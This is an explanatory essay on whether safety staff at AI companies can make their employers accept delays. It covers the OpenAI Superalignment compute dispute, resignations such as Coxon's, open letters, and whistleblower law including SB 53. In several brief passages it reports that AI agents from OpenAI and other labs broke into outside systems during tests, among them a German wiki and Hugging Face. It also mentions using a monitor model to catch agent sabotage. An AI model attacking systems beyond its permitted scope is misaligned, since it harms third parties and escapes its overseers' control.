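In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had resigned that month and written that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. He thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort on safety and security, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Its leaders also said it would be fine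 if safety standards delayed a release.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounds. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it was promising 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If its total then grew to 500 units, those 20 would be 4% of it. The wording also allowed OpenAI to deliver most of the power near the end of the four years, so it had not strictly broken the promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. But disbanding the team made it very hard for anyone to check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

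Constantin counts Superalignment as the first of three safety structures that OpenAI took apart, followed by its AGI Readiness team and then Preparedness. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded Preparedness. Still, the Superalignment dispute is useful evidence on premise 4 because chips that the safety researchers were using couldn't also be used to train or run products.

### Studies of ethics and safety staff

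Interviews and surveys can reach people who never speak to a reporter. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles:

- The companies organized their work around product launches, which made it hard to get anyone to put ethics first.
- Managers rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, and ethical problems are difficult to measure.
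- Frequent reorganizations cost the ethics workers the contacts and knowledge that they relied on.

The companies' ethics policies were only loosely connected to what people did, so anyone who raised a problem took on considerable personal risk, particularly people from marginalized backgrounds. The disputes at OpenAI fit this account fairly well. OpenAI based its monitoring decision on the release date, GPT-4o's testers had no number to offer, and the company broke up the Superalignment team within a year of creating it.

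In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even those in a fairly strong position often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they worried about their jobs or because the company had reasons not to listen. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to notice ethical problems isn't enough if they have no power to fix them.

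Both studies predate the current laws. Many of the engineers worked outside the large technology companies, and ethics workers often deal with issues such as bias, which seldom stop a launch. People with frustrating experiences may also be more willing to be interviewed. Both studies were designed to examine why concerns fail, not to count how often they do.

More recent accounts from inside frontier companies are mostly testimony, and some of it is favorable. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, written after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that before the dismissals they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly. They had little reason to flatter an employer that had just dismissed them, but they did have a reason to describe the earlier culture warmly, because they were arguing that the dismissals had damaged it. Their account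 is also compatible with the Times story, since a company can let employees object freely and still overrule them.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

These cases don't show that AI companies usually overrule their safety staff, because a warning that an executive rejected before a disaster is much more likely to make the news than a concern that a manager quickly resolved. The table shows two imaginary companies over one year.

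| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff raised | 200 | 20 |
| Concerns settled quietly | 195 | 10 |
| Concerns that executives overruled | 5 | 10 |
| Overruled concerns that leaked after something went wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Share overruled | 2.5% | 50% |

Company B overrules its staff 20 times as often as Company A does, but a newspaper reader would see two damning stories about each and might think the companies equally bad. Company B's staff also raise far fewer concerns, perhaps because they have learned that it's not worth the trouble.

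Company A's low rate could be misleading too. Suppose that 190 of its 200 concerns were easy to fix, but fixing the other 10 would have delayed a release. If all five overruled concerns were among those 10, executives overruled half of the concerns that Premise 4 is about, and the overall rate of 2.5% would make the company look much better than it should.

Judging companies by leaks can also make them look better than they are. If executives overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong, hardly anyone has a reason to talk about it, even if the company was lucky. Companies also announce decisions that reflect well on them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, and can keep quiet about the rest, at least for a time. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI didn't disclose for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki, in an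 incident much like the one at Hugging Face.

Every case here comes from OpenAI, but that doesn't prove OpenAI is the worst. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests, but no comparable emails from those companies have become public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that OpenAI's safety practices were bad and that other companies' weren't much better. That is one critic's opinion, and his direct experience was of OpenAI.

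The cases rule out the strongest version of premise 4, that safety staff can always make a company accept delay, because the emails about monitoring did not lead to better monitoring. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that safety staff usually can, and testing that would require counting how often they succeed.

### Records that would supply the rate

The useful number is the share of concerns that executives overruled, among those that reached them and would have delayed a release or cost the company something else important. Companies probably already hold much of the information:

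- **Release decisions.** OpenAI's records of its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations would show how often executives rejected the group's advice.
- **Test and incident logs.** These would show who received an alert, who decided whether to continue and what they knew. The decision on June 27 would be in these logs, but not in a list of release decisions.
- **Staff reports.** OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* describes an anonymous reporting line that the company opened in April 2024, and Anthropic has a similar channel.
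- **Launch schedules.** Planned and actual dates would help separate concerns that threatened a release from those that were cheap to fix.

Staff reports would leave out many of the most relevant concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists violations of law and intentional violations of company policy as AI safety misconduct, though it also invites reports that fit none of its categories. An employee who thinks a lawful test is reckless may not consider it misconduct, and may just email an executive, as the two employees did.

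Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write a record before each important decision, including who challenged it and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The records would also cover the smaller decisions that lead up to a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. An outside supervisor would read the full record and keep the challengers' names confidential, and the public would get a summary. Anyone with these records could count how many challenged decisions had changed.

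A company could still improve its rate by recording hundreds of trivial concerns that it was happy to fix. Someone outside the company would have to decide which concerns were serious and expensive to fix. Evaluators with an employee's access, like the METR team at Anthropic, could do this if their agreement let them see rejected warnings and publish the count. They could also survey staff about undue pressure, as Boeing did, which would pick up some concerns that people never put in writing.

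Investigators may get some of the records sooner. Axios reported that in August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could establish who knew what before July. But they would cover only one company in the months before something went wrong, so they would help little in estimating how often warnings succeed.

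## Resignations, open letters and the bargaining power of AI researchers

When executives reject employees' warnings, the employees can keep arguing or quit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called arguing "voice" and quitting "exit". He also applied the terms to citizens and to customers, who can complain to the manager or switch brands.

Hirschman noticed that an organization can get worse when people can easily leave it. His example was Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks for freight. He thought the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks. The railways could survive on public money without them, and no longer had to listen to their complaints.

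The same thing can happen to a safety team. Suppose three of its ten members would fight a risky launch and the other seven would go along with it. If the three can easily find other jobs, they will probably leave first. The company can replace them and still have a team of ten, but perhaps nobody on it will object to the next launch.

OpenAI may have lost objectors this way in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, said that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI and that only about 16 remained by August. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This is one critic's count, and some of those who stayed had moved to similar work on other teams.

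Being able to quit can also give researchers more influence inside a company, because managers listen more carefully to people they need to keep. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give safety staff little formal power over releases, so premise 3 depends heavily on this bargaining power.

### Are AI researchers harder to replace than rocket engineers?

Thiokol's seal engineers worked for the only company that made the space shuttle's boosters. Boeing's engineers had somewhat more choice of employer, but only Boeing and Airbus build large airliners in quantity. AI researchers can choose among several frontier companies that compete to hire them. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

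Companies offer that kind of money mainly to people who can make models more capable. A company that loses its best training researcher may fall behind, whereas losing a safety researcher who wanted to delay a launch removes an obstacle in the short run, though it may harm the company later. Safety researchers also have fewer places to go if they object to the race itself, since their employer's rivals are racing too.

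Boeing's engineers had the advantage of a union, which AI researchers generally lack. In 2000 they went on strike for 40 days over pay and benefits and won better terms. But the union didn't get them a second sensor on the 737 MAX, so being able to bargain over pay doesn't automatically give engineers a say over safety.

Researchers can also put pressure on companies by choosing where to work. Amodei wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

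Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but noted that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters. The method also probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy. To attract recruits, a rival might publish longer safety reports, but it is much less likely to shelve a finished model.

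### Google and Project Maven

The best-known staff protest over AI began at Google in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

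That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. No law required either step, and Google probably would not have taken them then without the protest.

Giving up the Maven contract cost Google little. Press reports put the contract at about $9 million at first, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. Google also gave up a chance at larger military contracts, but it could easily afford to. Other contractors kept working on Maven, so the staff changed what Google did without stopping the program.

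Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the 2018 protest, had left more than five years earlier. The employees had won a promise that Google could withdraw on its own, and holding Google to it would have required people who were still at the company and willing to protest again.

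### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's staff showed far more power in November 2023. On November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though, as a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on November 21.

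The staff had several things in their favor:

- Almost everyone signed, so the board would have been left running a company with hardly any employees.
- Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so they could leave without much personal risk.
- Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.
- Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back.

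Safety staff who wanted to delay a model would have much less bargaining power. Their colleagues would be divided, the delay might lower the value of everyone's shares, and investors would probably oppose it. A rival might hire them, but would be unlikely to hire the whole company.

The employees used their power against the only body that could overrule the chief executive. The board never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular safety dispute, so the letter wasn't necessarily a vote against safety. But three directors focused on the dangers of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Goldman's article, and Kokotajlo said there was "no turning back after that". OpenAI's board can still reverse a decision to release a model, but directors now know what the staff can do if they think the board has gone too far.

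### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day and later reached 1,171. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported more than 1,300 by September.

The signatories thought that companies might be close to automating AI research and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

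Both researchers and executives signed the statement. The executives included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

The statement is good evidence for premise 2, that insiders want more than the law requires, although many signatories weren't safety staff. But it can't show whether insiders could change a reluctant employer's mind, because Amodei signed it himself and didn't need persuading. Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

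Asking a government for help makes some sense here, since the signatories thought that competition kept any one company from slowing down. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. But signing the statement didn't require anyone to change their own work. On August 28, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

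| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Request | Cancel a military contract and promise never to build warfare technology | Reinstate Altman and resign | Support tools for slowing automated AI research |
| Threat | About a dozen people resigned | Nearly all the staff would leave for Microsoft | None |
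| Result | Google let the contract lapse and made a narrower pledge, which it dropped in 2025 | Altman returned within days | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |

### Shares, and the fear of a worse rival

Even if AI researchers are hard to replace, they may not want to use their power, partly because it could lose them money. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion. Suppose a researcher owns 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion. Her shares are worth $10 million, and if delaying a model cuts the company's value by 5%, she loses $500,000.

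She may still support the delay, but she has a reason to find the arguments against it convincing, and so do most of her colleagues. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what seems reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so he found it unsurprising that companies decide it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

Shares can also make people more independent. A researcher who has already sold $10 million of them can afford to resign and can speak more freely than an engineer with a mortgage and one possible employer. The pressure is probably greatest just before shares vest (become the employee's to keep) or before the employee can sell them.

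The other reason is the belief that a rival would act worse. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building AI partly because they worry about less responsible competitors. If researchers at three companies each think their own employer is the most careful, at most one group is right.

This belief weakens bargaining power more than money does, because it affects people who care only about safety. They may not threaten to leave precisely because they think the threat would work.

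### What the people who resigned said

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, after a dispute over computing power for his Superalignment team. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about computing power was fairly specific, and as the team's co-leader he was in a position to know. Leike joined Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, left OpenAI the same week as Leike but said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI.

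Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a much vaguer warning. Gizmodo reported that he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic, but he gave no example and didn't explain why he was leaving. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

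Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's advertising plans, about which she expressed "deep reservations" in a New York Times essay. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She worried that OpenAI could use this information to manipulate them. Her objection had little to do with catastrophic risk.

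Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and attracted far more attention than any of them. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Because he worked on pretraining rather than safety, Anthropic may have found him harder to replace.

In a series of posts, he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though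 he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His resignation is evidence of what a well-placed employee feared, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had overruled anyone.

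Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believed. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that developers think their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees are the most worried. He added that researchers could nudge AI toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align it.

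The writer Cal Newport says in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks do at least show that an Anthropic employee can say alarming things in public without losing the job right away.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, credited the employees who confirmed what Coxon had said. The publicity was also well organized, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted.

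Anthropic responded that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Dozens of members of Congress had already called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

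The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited one resignation with getting three senators with very different views behind the same legislation after years of hearings had failed to do so, though the resignation may not have been the only cause.

But much of it was under way before Coxon resigned on September 8. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in July that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and both had paused some evaluations, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. On September 6, Pachocki had endorsed voluntary slowing and binding rules.

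Amodei said he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His commitment to embedded evaluators probably took more than four days to plan. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people read what he wrote, but Amodei would probably have called for something similar without him.

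Both bills were under way before Coxon resigned. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal program to assess AI systems. They later pressed for a vote and, in a letter to congressional leaders, cited the hacks by AI agents as the reason to act, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause advanced AI by the time of the resignation. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on September 23, and it would ban superintelligence and create a new federal agency, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

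Coxon's clearest effect was to draw attention to these proposals. Solender reported that the warnings renewed interest in several existing bills, including one that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch". But the attention didn't lead to a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

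The companies also did less than Coxon had suggested. He thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf didn't think the industry should be left to regulate itself. A slowdown that lets every company keep its place would set the leader back much less than the pause Anthropic had once promised to make alone.

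### How much should a resignation change an outsider's mind?

People frequently leave AI companies, often without saying why. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other, and CNN couldn't establish the reason. An outsider who treated every departure as a warning would soon conclude that every company was reckless.

Suppose half of AI companies are careful and half are reckless, and an outsider doesn't know which kind a particular company is. The table gives invented figures for how often three events happen in a year at each kind of company.

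| What the outsider learns | Chance at a careful company | Chance at a reckless company | New estimate that the company is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular safety researcher has left without giving a reason | 10% | 13% | 57% |
| At least one departing researcher has publicly called the company reckless | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| At least one has published proof that executives rejected a serious warning to meet a launch date | 2% | 20% | 91% |

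To see where the second estimate comes from, imagine 100 companies of each kind. In a year, researchers resign with a public accusation at 30 of the careful companies and 60 of the reckless ones. So 60 of the 90 accused companies, or 67%, are reckless. The outsider should be more worried than before, but one in three accused companies is still careful.

An event is stronger evidence that a company is reckless the more often it happens at reckless companies than at careful ones. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a quiet departure, since careful companies lose people too, but a great deal from published proof of recklessness, which would rarely come out of a careful company. The emotional force of an event and the number of views it gets don't change how strong the evidence is.

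A careful company might also hire people who are unusually worried about AI and may be quicker to resign in public. If that raised the careful company's figure in the second row from 30% to 50%, the estimate would fall from 67% to about 55%. This may apply to Anthropic, which has long attracted people who fear advanced AI. With the original figures, a year without a public accusation should lower the outsider's estimate to 36%, but the drop should be smaller if departing employees are afraid to speak.

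Leike's complaint about computing power was more informative than an ordinary accusation because it was specific and Fortune's reporting supported it. Sharma's letter was closer to an unexplained departure. Coxon made a public accusation but told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which partly offsets the accusation as evidence against Anthropic. He also accused both companies, so his resignation is stronger evidence of the dangers of the race than of which company handles them worse.

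Several resignations shouldn't count as independent warnings. One can encourage the next, and researchers at the same company may be reacting to the same event. If five people resign over one canceled safety project, outsiders have learned about one bad decision, though possibly a serious one.

### Should worried researchers stay or leave?

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a case for staying at AI companies. He imagined a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and isn't very concerned about losing control of it. Around ten of its employees take the danger seriously. They can't slow the company down, but they have a little computing power and can introduce safety measures that require few resources and don't annoy their colleagues too much.

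Shlegeris thinks such a small group could still reduce the risk noticeably. For example, its members might set up a second model to monitor the company's AI agents for signs of sabotage, which might not happen if they all resigned.

This is a good reason for some researchers to stay but a poor one for outsiders to rely on them, because Shlegeris assumes that premise 4 is false. The ten employees he describes could not make the company accept an expensive delay. Even cheap measures can be hard to secure, as the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring found.

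One argument for leaving is that safety staff, like privacy teams, can help a company by reassuring customers and regulators, even when they fail to make it safer. A researcher who leaves takes away some of that reassurance and can speak publicly about dangers that are harder to discuss as an employee.

Staying can also change the person who stays. Hirschman wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government, hoping to do more good inside. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, which made them easy to discount. He also saw a case for staying, because it helps to have somebody sensible in government during a crisis. But that person has to be willing to object loudly or resign when the crisis comes, which is harder after years of putting it off.

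Kokotajlo's experience gives some support to both staying and leaving. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference. He also wished he had left earlier.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions", so he was asking them to speak up, not simply to quit. Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like his left people anxious and unsure what to do. The complaint is partly fair, because he gave researchers little idea of which conditions to demand or how to get them.

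Safety researchers could start by deciding in advance what would make them leave. A researcher might tell her manager in January that she will resign if the company releases a model before outside testers have finished with it. By October she may have gotten used to unfinished tests, as space shuttle engineers got used to damaged O-rings, but she can still compare her current judgment with the one she made in January.

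A group could go further with a conditional pledge. For example, 100 researchers could each promise to resign over a specified breach, but only if at least 60 of the others do the same. Nobody would have to take the risk alone, and executives would risk losing dozens of researchers instead of one safety researcher. The pledge would be far stronger if pretraining researchers like Coxon joined it, since the company needs them to build its next model.

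Such a pledge would still be harder to carry out than the threat of November 2023. The signatories would be giving up shares to delay a product, whereas OpenAI's staff were protecting theirs. Many would also join a rival and help it catch up, unless they left the industry as Coxon did. And executives might call their bluff, because employees who believe a worse company will win if they leave have a reason to stay.

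## Dismissals, confidentiality agreements and legal protection for safety staff

Researchers who stay and object can still lose their jobs, unlike those who resign in protest, and how freely they object depends partly on whether the law would protect them.

Most whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, such as an accountant who finds false invoices. It does much less for safety staff who want a company to do more than the law requires, because the risks they object to are usually legal for the company to take.

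In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. They add that most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

### One researcher, three people she could tell

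Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, two days before her company plans to release it. The company's safety framework allows the release and its public report describes the risk accurately, so American law allows the release too. The table shows whether each law or proposal would protect her job if she warned the board, a regulator or a journalist.

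| Law or proposal | Board | Regulator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No, because the release is legal | No, for the same reason | No |
| SB 53 | Probably | Yes, if she tells the state Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, if she worked in Europe | Yes, if she reasonably believes the release breaches the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Only in an emergency or after other reports have failed |
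| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly to the danger | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, because the release is legal | No, for the same reason | No |

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 improves on California's general law because it can protect a researcher who reports a danger when her company has broken no rule. The relevant section, which FindLaw reproduces, sets three conditions:

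- She must be a "covered employee", whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to settle it.
- She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, resulting from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage).
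- She must tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

A pathogen would probably meet the second condition. If the model could help someone kill 20 people, SB 53 would not protect a researcher who warned about it unless the company had also broken a rule.

Any employee, whether or not they work on safety, can report a violation of SB 53 itself to the state. A company violates the law if it skips outside testing that its framework promises. Safety staff who get a firm promise into the framework therefore also widen what their colleagues can safely report later.

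Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported on its investigation every month. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A quarterly update would come too late for a release two days away, though the company could pass the warning on sooner.

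LawAI expects that companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. For example, a report about pathogen results that only four people had seen would be easy to trace. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim, so she could lose if her warning was sincere but had little evidence behind it.

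If the company did fire her, she would have to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge could grant her temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak.

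The law's financial provisions are weaker. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI also expects that a wronged employee could sue for damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists the lack of compensatory and punitive damages as a fault of the law. The whistleblower section provides for attorney's fees and court orders but doesn't mention damages. It preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee would have to seek damages under those.

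### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Critics' first complaint is that the law protects too few people. San Francisco Public Press reported that last-minute changes weakened the bill's whistleblower provisions and that the final text leaves out many job roles. Contractors do much of the testing at AI companies, and LawAI thinks the law doesn't cover most of them. LawAI also found no protection for outside evaluators.

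A second problem is that a protected report may not lead to any action. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. The researcher in the example might keep her job, but the company could still release the model on Friday.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that the law also puts a moral burden on a few employees, who now have the right to report a catastrophic risk and may feel that nobody else will.

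There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. LawAI acknowledges that the people responsible for assessing these risks are also best placed to judge them, so giving only them the strongest protection should produce better-informed reports. It would also leave the Attorney General's office, which has little expertise in AI, with fewer weak claims to sort through.

If legislators had held out for stronger protection, they might have gotten none. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch", yet several business groups opposed it or wanted it amended, according to the California State Assembly.

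The argument from expertise supports limiting who can report, but it doesn't justify the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, because a biologist on the safety team is just as qualified to assess a danger that could kill 20 people.

### Europe, and the bills in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Like ordinary American law, it protects people who report breaches. But the AI Act imposes a stricter duty on companies by requiring them to mitigate systemic risks, so a researcher who thinks a release is dangerous may well have grounds to report it as illegal.

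The directive also covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and, as LawAI notes, family members. It protects someone who goes to the press if an official report has brought no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But it works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use it against her American employer.

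The strongest proposal in Congress is Senator Chuck Grassley's bipartisan bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The danger wouldn't have to threaten 50 people. They could report to regulators, members of Congress or people inside the company with the power to act.

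Under the proposal, an employee who won her case would get her job back with double back pay, and the company couldn't use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass the defense bill.

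The words "appropriately respond" might require the researcher to show both that the pathogen risk is real and that the company's response fell short. Two days before a release, the company could also say that it was still responding. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the phrase.

A rival draft would do less for her. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes similar remedies, but only for people who report a violation of federal AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. California's general whistleblower law should survive that, but SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law might not, which could leave her worse off than she is today.

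The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies such as Meta if their warning involves securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A researcher reporting a pathogen risk would have to argue that her company had misled its shareholders about the model.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares and "A Right to Warn"

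Two kinds of contract can keep employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if everything they say is already public.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues valued his shares at nearly $2 million. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from agreements they had signed.

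OpenAI backed down because of bad publicity, not a court ruling. The threat had probably worked on other former employees, who signed, stayed silent and so attracted no reporters.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to:

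- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

SB 53 now meets part of the second request by requiring that reports made through the internal channel reach directors. It also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. But neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill covers the fourth request, and a company could still try to stop a former employee from criticizing it in a newspaper.

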